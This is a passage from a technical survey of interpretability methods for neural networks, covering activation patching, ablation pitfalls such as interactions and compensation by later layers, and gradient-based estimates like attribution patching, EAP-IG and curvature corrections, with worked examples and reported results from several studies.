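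There are two directions in which to change a unit. Removing it means starting from the normal run and giving the unit its baseline value, which tests whether the output needs the unit. Restoring it means starting from the baseline run and giving the unit its normal value, which tests whether the unit is enough to bring the output back. Work on language models calls these noising and denoising. If $y_{-j}$ stands for the activations of all the other units in the layer, the two effects are

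$$\text{removal}_j = G(y_j, y_{-j}) - G(y'_j, y_{-j}), \qquad \text{restoration}_j = G(y_j, y'_{-j}) - G(y'_j, y'_{-j}).$$

The only difference is the state of the other units, but that can change the answer completely.

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. An AND gate is on only if both of its units are on, and an OR gate is on if at least one is. For activations of $0$ and $1$, AND is $h_1 h_2$ and OR is $h_1 + h_2 - h_1 h_2$. Both outputs go from $0$ to $1$ when the units change from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the activations $(1, 1)$.

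| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one unit | $1$ | $0$ |
| Gain from restoring one unit | $0$ | $1$ |
| Layer integrated gradients, each unit | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| Gradient times activation, each unit | $1$ | $0$ |

Each unit is necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate. Layer integrated gradients can't distinguish the gates, because on the straight line $(t, t)$ the gradient for $h_1$ is $t$ in the AND gate and $1 - t$ in the OR gate, and both average $1/2$. Removing a unit with a score of $1/2$ could therefore destroy the output or leave it unchanged.

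Gradient times activation predicts the effect of removal here because each gate is linear in one unit when the other is held fixed. Averaging gradients along a path protects against saturation, but it mixes slopes that answer different questions. The slope near the baseline helps predict the effect of restoring a unit, while the slope near the actual activations helps predict the effect of removing one.

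The removal effect minus the restoration effect measures how much the two units interact. It is $+1$ for AND, $-1$ for OR and $0$ for a plain sum. Calculating it requires both experiments. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in circuits, removal experiments can't recover every part of an OR gate and restoration experiments can't recover every part of an AND gate. Either kind of experiment recovers every part of a sum.

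Late components can also pass restoration's sufficiency test just because they come late. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between word positions, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its saved activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still missing.

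Real networks have many more than two units. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others. These interaction terms grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and they are negligible if the model is close to linear between the two. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) concludes that patching one place at a time can't, in general, show whether two attention heads interact. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean squared difference between rival hypotheses about an interaction was more than ten times as large when both heads changed as when only one did. Testing the missing combinations solves the problem for one pair of heads, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of heads.

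### Three comparisons of scores with ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared importance scores with ablation on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they found the ten filters with the highest conductance and switched them off one at a time by setting the filter's bias to $-\infty$, which makes its output zero after the ReLU. They recorded how far the predicted class's score fell. They repeated the process for the other importance scores, and also compared scores with ablation in a network that classifies the sentiment of text. The table gives the correlations between each importance score and the effect of ablation.

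| Score | Images | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Conductance came second both times. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain that ablating filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step, so the test "artifactually" favours gradient times activation. They are right about the mechanism, but the result is still useful for choosing a score to predict what would happen without a particular filter. Conductance measures a different change, in which all the filters move together from their values on a black image.

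Internal influence did badly on text because it doesn't multiply the gradient by any change in activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues trace its negative correlation to the word embeddings, whose values are mostly negative, so leaving them out reverses the sign of many scores. Gradient times activation probably gave a near-perfect result because only one layer of ten neurons separates the filters from the class score, which leaves little room for nonlinearity.

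The image correlations cover only filters with high scores, so they can't show whether some important filters received low scores, as might happen in an OR gate.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many high-conductance filters they had to remove before the network changed its prediction. The average was 3.7 out of 5,484. Only three photographs required removing more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs. This is good evidence that conductance identifies filters the network's predictions depend on, at least as a group. A comparison with gradient times activation or randomly chosen filters would make the evidence stronger.

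In their feature-selection test, described earlier, conductance beat gradient times activation, the reverse of the ablation result. The results can differ because the feature-selection test measures how much information the filters carry about the class, not whether the network uses it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden activations. A probe can be perfectly accurate about information that the model never uses.

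In a 2018 study, Shrikumar and colleagues changed many neurons at once in a network that classifies handwritten digits, using a black image as the baseline. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from baseline and reset them to their baseline values. They then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' importance scores. The output was the top class's score minus the average score over all classes.

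| Method | Mean error, layer 1 | Mean error, layer 2 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| Gradient times change from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale and RevealCancel | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 s |

Using ten times as many steps didn't improve conductance, so its errors don't come from a poor approximation of the integral. Completeness guarantees the right total only when every neuron in the layer returns to its baseline. If only 10% of them do, the sum of their scores can be wrong by as much as their interactions with the other 90%. RevealCancel, which DeepLIFT applied to the later, fully connected layers, reduced the error in the second layer by 43%. This fits the rule's purpose, which is to handle positive and negative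 contributions that cancel inside a nonlinearity.

A single gradient did as well as conductance in about a fortieth of the time. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting this elsewhere, because a single gradient fails under saturation. They also say better batching would make conductance faster.

Lundstrom and colleagues tested rankings instead of individual scores. They averaged each neuron's conductance over the training images of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, then set neurons to zero in rank order and measured accuracy on test images. In an early convolutional layer, zeroing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy. Zeroing the lowest-ranked first preserved accuracy better than zeroing neurons at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They suggest that importance is spread evenly there because the network has to distinguish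 1,000 categories.

They also ranked neurons by their conductance on pictures of lemons. Removing the highest-ranked neurons soon made the network worse at recognising lemons. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons from the convolutional layer made the network very accurate on lemons, but its accuracy on the median category was lower than with random removal. If accuracy counts only photographs of lemons, the gain could arise because the damaged network predicts "lemon" too often, not because the remaining neurons recognise lemons well.

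Another of their experiments contains what looks like a natural OR gate. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they summed each neuron's conductance from only the pixels around the right-hand light, then set the top 1% of neurons by this measure to zero. The input attributions moved to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. Either light is enough to identify the picture, so the neurons for one light can have high attribution without being necessary for the answer.

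### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues give a definition of faithfulness that separates the two ways in which such evidence can fail. They call an attribution faithful, for a given set of interventions and a given tolerance, if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
- Validity: training exposed the model to the altered states, or explicitly regularised it for them.

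Agreement corresponds to the second premise of the argument from scores to causes, that the score equals the effect of changing the unit. Validity is a strict version of the third premise, that the network processes the change as it processes ordinary inputs.

Whether a score is faithful depends on the set of interventions we test it against. In the AND gate, layer integrated gradients is off by $1/2$ when we remove one unit but exact when we remove both. Dhamdhere, Shrikumar and Lundstrom and their colleagues used different interventions in their studies, so we can't use their results to produce a single ranking of the methods. They also measured agreement without checking validity.

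Few networks meet the validity condition for changes to hidden units. Madsen and colleagues meet it for changes to the input by training their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words, so a prompt with a masked word is a normal input for that model. Dropout does something similar for hidden units by setting random activations to zero during training, but many networks don't use it. A change that fails the condition can still give the right answer, but we then need some other reason to believe it.

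### Unusual activations

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of interventions often push activations away from the values a network normally produces. The paper distinguishes harmless cases from harmful ones by how the later layers respond.

A small network shows how bad a pernicious case can be. Suppose two units are equal on every real input, and the output is

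$$h_1 + 10\max(h_1 - h_2 - 0.5,\; 0).$$

The second term is always zero in normal use, so the output is just $h_1$, which is $1$ at $(1, 1)$. If we set $h_2$ to zero, the second term becomes $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ and the output rises to $6$. From this ablation, we would conclude that $h_2$ strongly suppresses the output, although it doesn't affect the output on any ordinary input. Layer integrated gradients gives $h_2$ a score of $0$, because the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ keeps the units equal. When a score and an ablation disagree, the ablation isn't always the better guide to how the network normally works.

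Taking the replacement value from a real input doesn't solve the problem in this example. Patching in $h_2$ from an input where both units are $0$ produces the same impossible pair, $(1, 0)$, even though each value occurs normally on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend patching over ablation, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

### The size of an ablation

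The replacement value also determines how large the change is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied language models that judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired each statement with a version that has the opposite answer. If a neuron's activations on the two statements are $a$ and $a'$, replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

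The dose is $1$ if the neuron keeps its normal value and $-1$ if it is set to its value on the opposite statement. At $0$, the neuron's value is midway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model was given.

Suppose a neuron has activation $6$ on a true statement and $4$ on the matching false one. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = 2(5 - 0)/(4 - 6) = -5$. Besides removing the signal for "true", this gives the later layers a signal for "false" five times as strong as the false statement would.

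Replacing the activation with its average over the dataset is safer, but the dose still varies between pairs. If the average is $5$, the dose for this pair is $0$, as intended. For another pair with activations $5.6$ and $5.2$, the dose is $-2$. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the dose depends on the data for zero, mean and random replacements alike. Two studies can therefore produce different estimates of a neuron's importance just because they changed it by different amounts.

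### When later layers compensate

An ablation can also understate what a unit does in the normal run, because later layers change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the predicted word, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is what ablation measures, with later layers allowed to change.

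For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. After McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named the response of the attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They caution that a small ablation effect doesn't make a component unimportant.

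This model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching models to compensate. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also found compensation in an image network, using random changes of matching size as controls. The compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

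#### Standing opposition or a backup?

There are two ways for later layers to compensate, and gradient scores treat them differently. Suppose a unit has activation $x = 1$ and adds $x$ to the output directly. In one network, a later layer always subtracts 70% of it:

$$F = x - 0.7x.$$

In another, a backup switches on only when $x$ is low:

$$F = x + 0.7\max(1 - 2x,\; 0).$$

Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by $0.3$ in both networks, and the direct effect is $1$ in both. But gradient times activation is $0.3$ in the first network and $1$ in the second, because the gradient includes opposition that is active in the normal run but doesn't include a backup that hasn't switched on yet. Layer integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives $0.3$ in both networks, because its path reaches the region where the backup is active.

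Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation is mostly of the first kind. In four language models, they changed the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the true-or-false signal, and measured how the effects of neurons and other directions in later layers varied with the dose. Most responses were close to straight lines, whereas a backup would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. Lines fitted at doses of $1$, $0$ and $-1$ also predicted the responses at $\pm\tfrac12$ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

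On this account, what looks like repair is the removal of an opposing effect that was already present. This evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at a single word, and the straight-line relationship holds only for doses between $-1$ and $1$. Zero ablation often falls outside that range. On a second task, in the small model GPT-2, seven of the ten attention heads that could be tested fit the pattern, so there may still be backups elsewhere.

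*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of opposition in normal runs. In five of seven families of language models, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution reduced the opposition, and in some early layers turned it into support. The researchers note that this last response may have a different cause, since removing a whole layer puts the model in an unusual state.

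#### Compensation and model size

Compensation seems to hide less of the damage in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They removed the attention heads that copy the right name from earlier in the sentence, and measured the model's preference for that name over the wrong one. They then split the result into four parts:

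$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and $H$ is how much the preference actually fell. $R$ is the part restored because other heads stopped suppressing the right name, and $B$ is the change in all the remaining components. $N$ accounts for the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the output.

They compared models of different sizes from the Pythia family, which share the same training data. In each, they removed enough heads to take away $0.5$ of direct contribution. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about $0.55$, so the preference for the right name rose slightly. Someone who ablated only that model might conclude that the heads were useless or even harmful. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the preference fell by $0.38$.

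To check that the other heads were responsible, Gupta and colleagues repeated the removal while holding selected compensating heads at their normal outputs. Holding them there changed the fall from $-0.07$ to $0.73$ in the small model, where the direct contribution removed was $0.80$, and from $0.58$ to $1.02$ in the large model, where it was $0.85$. The large model's heads were therefore still compensating, but they offset less of the loss. The smaller models had more suppression to release. These results cover only one kind of sentence, though a second model family showed the same trend with size.

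Freezing the later components in this way measures something closer to the removed heads' role in the normal run, whereas plain ablation measures what would happen if the heads were gone. Someone who plans to delete part of a model needs plain ablation, but explaining how the model reached an answer also requires accounting for compensation. A large drop after a reasonable ablation is decent evidence that a unit matters, but a small drop is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

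### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Even a perfect intervention on a network reveals only causes inside the network. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) want attributions to reflect causes in the world instead. Their main example is gene regulation, where a protein called a transcription factor affects how active a target gene is. If a network bases its prediction entirely on the target gene, ordinary integrated gradients gives the transcription factor no credit, although it is the biological cause.

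Their method adds the known causal links between inputs to the integration path. Suppose the network's output is simply the target gene's activity, $F = x_2$, and in the cell each unit of the transcription factor $x_1$ adds $2$ to $x_2$. With baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, the two methods give:

| | Transcription factor $x_1$ | Target gene $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | $0$ | $3$ |
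| Causal integrated gradients | $2$ | $1$ |

Both rows add up to the output of $3$. The second row assigns $x_1$ the $2$ units of gene activity that it caused and $x_2$ the remaining $1$ unit, which has some other source. This breaks the dummy axiom, because $x_1$ gets a score although the network does not use it.

Changing $x_1$ in the network's input and leaving $x_2$ alone would not affect the output. Blocking the transcription factor in a real cell would lower $x_2$, which would lower the network's prediction for that cell by $2$. Integrated gradients measures the effect of the first change, and the causal version measures the effect of the second. In simulated gene data, where Michiels and colleagues knew the true regulators, their method identified those regulators more accurately than ordinary integrated gradients.

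The causal version needs a map of which genes regulate which, and that map has to come from biology, not from experiments on the network. If ablating a hidden unit that tracks the target gene changes the prediction, the network uses that unit, but the target gene may still be only a by-product of whatever drives the cell's behaviour.

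## Gradient estimates of interventions in language models

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component it tests, and large language models have far too many components to test each one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each neuron separately at each token position, which gives 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand forward passes a second, patching each of them once would take a month.

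Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching to avoid this cost. It uses the gradients from a single backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each component. In early tests the estimates were often far off, and researchers have since published several corrections. Some bring the estimate closer to the actual effect of patching a single component, while others produce better circuits, which is a different goal.

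### One backward pass for every component

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the normal prompt, $a'$ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and $\delta = a' - a$ the difference. Write $M(a)$ for the target as a function of this one activation, with the prompt and all earlier computation held fixed. Patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a),$$

and attribution patching estimates it as

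$$\hat\Delta = \delta \cdot \nabla M(a).$$

The activation of an attention head is a list of numbers, so the dot product adds up one product for each number. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass from the target on the normal prompt gives the gradients. These three passes are enough to estimate the effect of intervening on each component in the model.

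If the replacement value is zero, then $\delta = -a$, and the estimate is the negative of gradient times activation, because it predicts the change from removing the component. The two methods therefore make the same error when the slope changes between $a$ and $a'$. Taking the gradient on the contrasting prompt estimates the effect of restoring a component instead of removing it.

The same idea works for the connections between components. In a transformer, a component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so there is a connection, or edge, from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 117 million parameters, has 32,491 edges. To score an edge, we multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy called this edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms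 Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), and kept the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

### What the early tests found

Syed and colleagues compared the circuits EAP found with circuits researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. On two of the tasks, EAP recovered the published circuit better than an established method that patches edges one at a time. Surprisingly, its estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the measured patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

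The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, and Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two. That doesn't follow from the slope alone. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and with that correlation a least-squares line has a slope of about 0.5 even when the estimates and the true effects are equally spread out. There is better evidence of overestimation for the few edges with the largest estimates. When the researchers moved the activation gradually from one value to the other for those edges, the effect leveled off, so extrapolating from its initial slope did overestimate it.

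#### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturation in attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ measures how well the key matches the query. At $s = 10$ the weight is almost exactly $1$ and the slope is $0.000045$. Changing $s$ to $0$ would halve the weight, but the gradient estimate is a drop of only $0.0005$. To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly for each replaced query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after it. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes in total.

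The second problem arises when later layers compensate for a component's direct effect. Suppose replacing a component lowers the output by $1$ directly, and later layers offset $0.9$ of this, so the true drop is $0.1$. If the gradient overstates the offset by 10%, the estimated drop is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the correct value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, so that the offset can't cancel the direct effect in every pass. They then average the absolute estimates.

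Their improved method, AtP\*, combines both changes. They patch components in order of their AtP\* estimates, highest first. An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but an underestimated component may never be tested. To check for this, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed. In models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* usually improved on it. Kramár and colleagues tested only how well the estimates ranked the components, not whether the estimated effects were the right size.

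#### Integrated gradients for edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with saturation by combining EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions (five blends were enough in their tests), runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. It then multiplies the average by the change in the sender's activation.

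They judged a circuit by its faithfulness, here meaning how much of the behaviour survives when every edge outside the circuit takes its value from the contrasting prompt. EAP-IG improved on EAP most in two of six tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits recovered none of this behaviour until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score and found much smaller circuits that worked.

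Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG does not consistently estimate the effect of patching each edge more accurately than EAP, so accuracy may not fully explain why it works better. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the patching results than EAP's, above 0.8 on every task. But its errors were about as large, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with patching than EAP's did. It did better mainly on the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

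### Three procedures called integrated gradients

Part of the reason is that EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of patching one edge, even with an unlimited number of steps. In work on language models, "integrated gradients" refers to at least three procedures, which differ in what changes along the path. The main example above shows the difference. Its hidden units are $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, its output is $G = h_1 h_2$, and $x$ goes from $0$ to $1$.

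**Moving the input.** EAP-IG follows the path that the activations take as the input changes, so its average gradients are the internal influence scores, $1/3$ and $1/2$. Both activations change by $1$, so multiplying by the change leaves the scores at $1/3$ and $1/2$. They add up to $5/6$, although the output changes by $1$. Unlike conductance, EAP-IG isn't complete, because it multiplies each average gradient by the unit's total change and ignores when along the path that change happened.

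**Moving a whole layer.** The second procedure moves all the activations in a layer along a straight line, as layer integrated gradients does. The scores are $1/2$ and $1/2$. The procedure requires a separate set of runs for each layer. *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore lists its compute as the number of steps times the number of layers, while the compute for EAP-IG depends only on the number of steps.

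**Moving one unit.** The third procedure moves a single unit from its actual value to its baseline and keeps the others at their actual values. While $h_1$ moves, $h_2$ stays at $1$, so the gradient is $1$ all the way and the score is $1$. The same is true for $h_2$. These are exactly the drops we would see if we set each unit to zero by itself. That is true of any smooth network, by the fundamental theorem of calculus:

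$$\int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla M(a + t\delta)\, dt = M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \Delta.$$

| What moves | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input (EAP-IG) | $1/3$ | $1/2$ | $5/6$ |
| The whole layer | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1$ |
| One unit at a time | $1$ | $1$ | $2$ |

The integration path determines whether a score measures a unit's share of the output or the causal effect of changing that unit alone. Using more integration steps doesn't change which of these the score measures.

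Adding up single-unit effects counts the same drop twice, so they aren't always the more useful numbers. Testing a circuit means replacing thousands of edges at once, and scores that resemble shares of the total drop may better predict the result. This could help explain why EAP-IG finds better circuits without estimating individual edges more accurately. Mueller and colleagues also found that exact patching of every edge doesn't always lead to the best circuit.

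Hanna and colleagues also tried a simpler method that averages two gradients, one from each prompt. In the example, each unit's gradient is $1$ at one end of the path and $0$ at the other, so both units score $1/2$. EAP-IG clearly beat this method only on subject–verb agreement, so most of its advantage over EAP may come from using gradients from both ends of the path.

### Correcting for curvature

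Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, aim at the single-component effect. They start from the error of the straight-line estimate, which Taylor's theorem splits into two parts:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the target with respect to the activation, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of the distance, so for small changes the first term accounts for nearly all of the error. Zhang and Wang add this term to the estimate. Software can calculate $H\delta$ by differentiating the gradient, without building the whole table. On their hardware, the corrected estimate took about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

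The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network after the component. For a neuron, the curvature of the activation function immediately after it is easier to use, but in three models the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as this local value and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local value gave errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

The correction can also make the estimate worse if the change is large. Suppose the output is $a^5$ and patching moves $a$ from $1$ to $0$, which lowers the output by $1$. The slope at $a = 1$ is $5$, so attribution patching predicts a change of $-5$. The second derivative there is $20$, so the correction adds $10$, and the new estimate is $+5$, which is further from the true change and has the wrong sign. Splitting the move into five equal steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one gives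 $-0.85$.

#### Results on attention heads

Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five attention heads with the largest true effects and expressed the errors as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task uses sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
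|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Five steps removed more than 80% of the error on names in GPT-2 and Llama, but the correction barely helped on facts. The single-step correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, as in the $a^5$ example, because the patch changed the activations too much for one step.

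Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which helps detect repeated names, shows how such errors can affect a circuit. Patching gives it the seventh-largest effect of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching ranks it 27th because it underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads from attribution patching would leave it out. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th, although the corrected estimate is still only about half the true effect. Across all 144 heads, the correction hardly changed how well the ranking agreed with patching, so here it helped only a few heads near the cut-off.

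#### A warning score

Researchers usually want to know which estimates to distrust before patching anything. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. The score is $2$ in the $a^5$ example and $1.32$ for the misranked GPT-2 head.

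In a test on Pythia-410M, the score separated bad estimates (error above 50%) from good ones with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.70. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

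Those figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of those the score didn't flag. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound, but a high score is mainly a reason to check it. The AUC rose above 0.97 when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest changes in activation, so most of the score's mistakes may involve components that matter little.

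In the saturated attention example, the reliability score is $5$, a clear warning. But the correction raises the predicted drop only from $0.0005$ to $0.003$, while the true drop is $0.5$. The curve is so flat at the starting point that its second derivative there gives almost no information about the steep part. For a function with a sharp corner, such as $\min(y, 1)$, the first and second derivatives are both exactly zero at $y = 2$, so the correction doesn't change the estimate.

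#### Two problems with the comparison

Zhang and Wang compare their method with integrated gradients that moves one head at a time, which should converge to the exact patching effect as steps are added. On the name task in Pythia-410M, however, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. On facts in the three smaller models, ten steps of integrated gradients and five steps of the correction agreed to within half a percentage point, yet both were off by 32% to 64%. Curvature probably doesn't explain these errors, because extra steps should remove errors due to curvature. The estimates and the patching runs may have made slightly different changes to the model.

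The other problem is the amount of computation. Zhang and Wang say that integrated gradients for single heads is infeasible in Llama-3.1-8B, because its 1,024 heads would need 10,240 backward passes per prompt. But patching all 1,024 heads takes about 1,024 forward passes and gives the exact answer. The five-step correction has the same problem when run on one head at a time, since it needs ten backward passes to approximate what one forward pass would measure.

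A gradient method saves time only if one run serves many components. The appendix to the paper describes doing this by calculating $H\delta$ for all components together and reading off each component's part. For component $i$, this gives

$$\tfrac12\, \delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \tfrac12\, \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\, \delta_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j.$$

Only the first term on the right is part of the effect of patching component $i$ alone. The rest comes from its interactions with other components. In the main example, attribution patching correctly predicts that setting either unit to zero changes the output by $-1$. The first term is zero, so no correction is needed. The shared calculation still adds $1/2$ and gives $-1/2$, the negative of the unit's share of the output. For any quadratic output, the shared calculation gives the same result as moving all the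 components together.

The large improvements on names suggest that interactions between heads were small there, or that Zhang and Wang calculated those corrections separately. Anyone using the correction should check which of the two quantities the code returns.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

Patching a component also shows how wrong its estimate was. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) introduced Guided-AP, which uses these known errors to correct the estimates for unpatched components.

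On a single prompt, Guided-AP works in four steps:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Patch a small sample that includes components with small, medium and large estimates, and record the errors.
3. Add the median error to the estimate of every component that remains unpatched.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

Suppose the sampled errors are $0.01$, $0.02$, $0.02$, $0.03$ and $0.50$. The median, $0.02$, is close to the error of most components, while the mean, $0.116$, would overcorrect nearly all of them. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested. The sample also has to be representative. When they took the median error from only the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the overall error in eight of the nine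 combinations.

The natural alternative is to skip the correction and use the same time to patch more of the components with large estimates. Compared with that approach, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% for neurons in Gemma-2-9B, using 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons. In a model with 32 billion parameters, it lowered the error by 14% to 18%.

These gains do little for someone who only wants to find the most important neurons. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, and adding the same number to every unpatched estimate doesn't change their order unless they are ranked by absolute value. The benefit is more accurate estimates of the many small effects, which matter for adding effects up or comparing them between layers.

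Guided-AP can also use measurements from earlier prompts to correct its estimates. If attribution patching makes similar errors for a given head on many prompts, measuring a few of them is enough to correct the head's average effect on the rest. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this correction lowered the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% on facts. But it raised the error by 52% on the name task in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts weren't typical.

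One variant learns from curvature instead of exact measurements. It gives each component a random sign before calculating the shared second-order term, so that interactions between components cancel on average. It improved the name-task averages that the main version had made worse, but it lowered the error on facts by only 46%.

### Methods designed to find circuits

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradients with coefficients from different backward rules, similar to those of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Its main purpose is to find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, with about as much compute as attribution patching needs.

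GIM changes how gradients pass through the softmax and normalisation steps. Attention weights must sum to one, so lowering the weight on one word raises the weights on others. If two words carry the same information, shifting attention from one to the other leaves the output unchanged, so both patching and the ordinary gradient measure no effect. As Zhang and Wang describe it, GIM removes this kind of compensation from the backward pass. Both words can then receive importance scores, which is useful when looking for everything that takes part in a computation.

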